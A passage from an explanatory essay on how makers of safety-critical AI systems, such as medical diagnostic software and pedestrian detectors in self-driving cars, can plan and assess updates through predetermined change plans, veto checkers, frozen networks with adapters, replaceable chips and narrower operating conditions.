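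The developers tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and raised fewer false alarms. The versions agreed on 290 patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. The plan required evidence that neither the detection rate nor the rate of correct negative results had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points, and version 2 met this requirement.

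Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans. The researchers said the barriers to using them remain unidentified.

A plan for a car would need much stricter tests, because a 10-point margin would allow a detector that finds 99.98 percent of pedestrians to fall to nearly 90 percent. As with the forklift's voice commands, showing that an update causes fewer than one new miss per 10,000 pedestrians would take about 30,000 independent cases with no new misses. The table shows how the three parts might change.

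| Part of the plan | Fibresolve | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Add patient details to the scan | Retrain the same architecture on pictures of people it missed |
| Test | Compare both versions on 300 patients | Compare them on tens of thousands of pedestrians, with a limit for each group, then test the whole car |
| Protection if the update is wrong | A doctor considers other evidence | Install in stages, restore the old version or restrict driving |

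The whole-car test matters because a better detector can still interact badly with an unchanged planner. The plan must also cover faults that nobody has found yet. For example, it could call for retraining on any type of pedestrian the detector misses, since a list of known weaknesses would not include the road worker. For a press, the plan would have to specify whether the factory or only the maker may retrain the network, and which guards must stay in place meanwhile.

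Authorities in several countries would also have to accept the same plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Designs between frozen and updatable

A maker can reduce the need for reassessment by choosing which part of the system carries the safety claim.

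| Design | What carries the safety claim | What the maker can still fix | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional checker with a veto | The checker, its sensors and a safe fallback | The network, without redoing the checker's proof | The checker relies on the same faulty perception |
| Frozen base with a small adapter | Both together, unless the design limits the adapter | Errors that the small part can correct | The base discards the information needed |
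| Replaceable chip | The network on each chip | Anything in the network | Cars keep the old chip until a workshop replaces it |
| Narrower operating conditions | The unchanged network and the system that enforces the limits | Hazards tied to a recognisable condition | The hazard can occur anywhere |

### A checker that can overrule the network

A checker can be a short program that engineers review line by line. For example, it could apply the brakes whenever an obstacle in the car's path is closer than the stopping distance:

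d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. With a delay t of 0.3 seconds and braking a of 6 metres per second squared, d is about 20 metres. Engineers can prove that the program commands braking whenever its sensors report an obstacle within that distance. The proof still holds after the maker retrains the planner, as long as the planner can't bypass the checker.

The checker will also miss the road worker if it relies on the same camera network. A radar or laser scanner that measures distance directly would give it independent information, though that sensor could fail for other reasons, such as dirt covering it. A distance check also guards only against collisions with obstacles ahead. It might not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because the lane in front of them may have been clear.

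A veto does harm when the network was right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* tests a veto on a model that answers questions about images, where a vetoed question goes unanswered. The veto's developers set the threshold by measuring how many originally correct answers it would discard. A car doesn't have the option of giving no answer. If its checker braked needlessly once every 1,000 km, a driver covering 15,000 km a year would experience 15 such stops, and a vehicle following closely might hit the car from behind.

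### A frozen base with a small changeable part

Freezing most of a network's weights does not by itself preserve its old behaviour. Ricci and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image network so that it could recognise twice as many categories. The error rate on the original categories rose from 13.28 to 19.44 percent. Some increase was likely, since each image could now be assigned to more wrong categories. Negative flips, images that the old network classified correctly and the new one did not, made up 7.08 percent of the images. Training designed to limit these flips reduced them to 3.26 percent.

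Taalas's adapter memory raises the same difficulty, because even a small adapter can change every output. The designer therefore has to limit what the adapter can do. If a program stops it from changing any label's score by more than 0.1, a label that leads by more than 0.2 will stay first, and engineers would need to reassess only the closer cases. But this limit would also stop the adapter from correcting an error in which the road worker's score was far below the background's.

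Another option is to add a second, updatable detector alongside the frozen one and have the car treat an object as a pedestrian if either detector reports it as one. Updating the second detector then can't make the car miss anyone the frozen detector finds, so the maker mainly has to check for extra false alarms. An update could still make the car miss people whom only the previous version of the second detector found.

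### A replaceable chip

If the hardwired network sits on a separate module, a workshop can replace that module without changing the rest of the car's computer. The maker can then correct any weight, but it has to assess the new network as thoroughly as any other retrained version. The new chip must also work with the old one's connections, power supply and cooling, and meet the same time limits, possibly many years after the car was designed.

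The price of a replacement affects how soon the maker corrects a fault. If a new chip and the workshop visit together cost €300 per car, correcting 100,000 cars costs €30 million, so the maker may wait until it can fix several faults together. Some owners will also ignore the notice to replace the chip, so the car could read the chip's version at every start and apply a lower speed limit or other restrictions until a workshop installs the new chip.

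### Narrowing the operating conditions

Restricting where or when the car drives leaves every weight unchanged, so it can't cause negative flips. Suppose the old network made 1,000 errors in 100,000 test cases, and 600 of those errors occurred in the 10,000 cases with rain. If the maker excludes rain from the operational design domain (ODD), 400 errors remain in 90,000 cases, and the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.44 percent. That is a larger improvement than retraining achieved in the earlier example, but the car can no longer drive in rain.

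The maker also keeps most of its operating record. If the cars have driven 30 million hours, a tenth of them in rain, the 27 million dry hours still count. But engineers need a reason to believe that rain caused the failures. If they exclude whatever conditions each failure occurred in, the remaining record will always show no failures, even if the next one could happen in any conditions.

A lower speed can help if the network recognises the hazard late. Under the checker's assumptions, a car at 30 km/h stops in about 8 metres, so it could stop for a road worker it detects 10 metres away. If it never detects her, a lower speed makes a collision less severe but does not make the car brake.

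The restriction also depends on the car recognising when it applies. If rain starts during a journey, the car has to drive to a safe stopping place in the conditions that the maker has excluded. Afdideh and colleagues' procedure includes an alarm for when the model in use is failing and its retrained replacement has also failed the tests. Restricting use may then be the only quick remedy.
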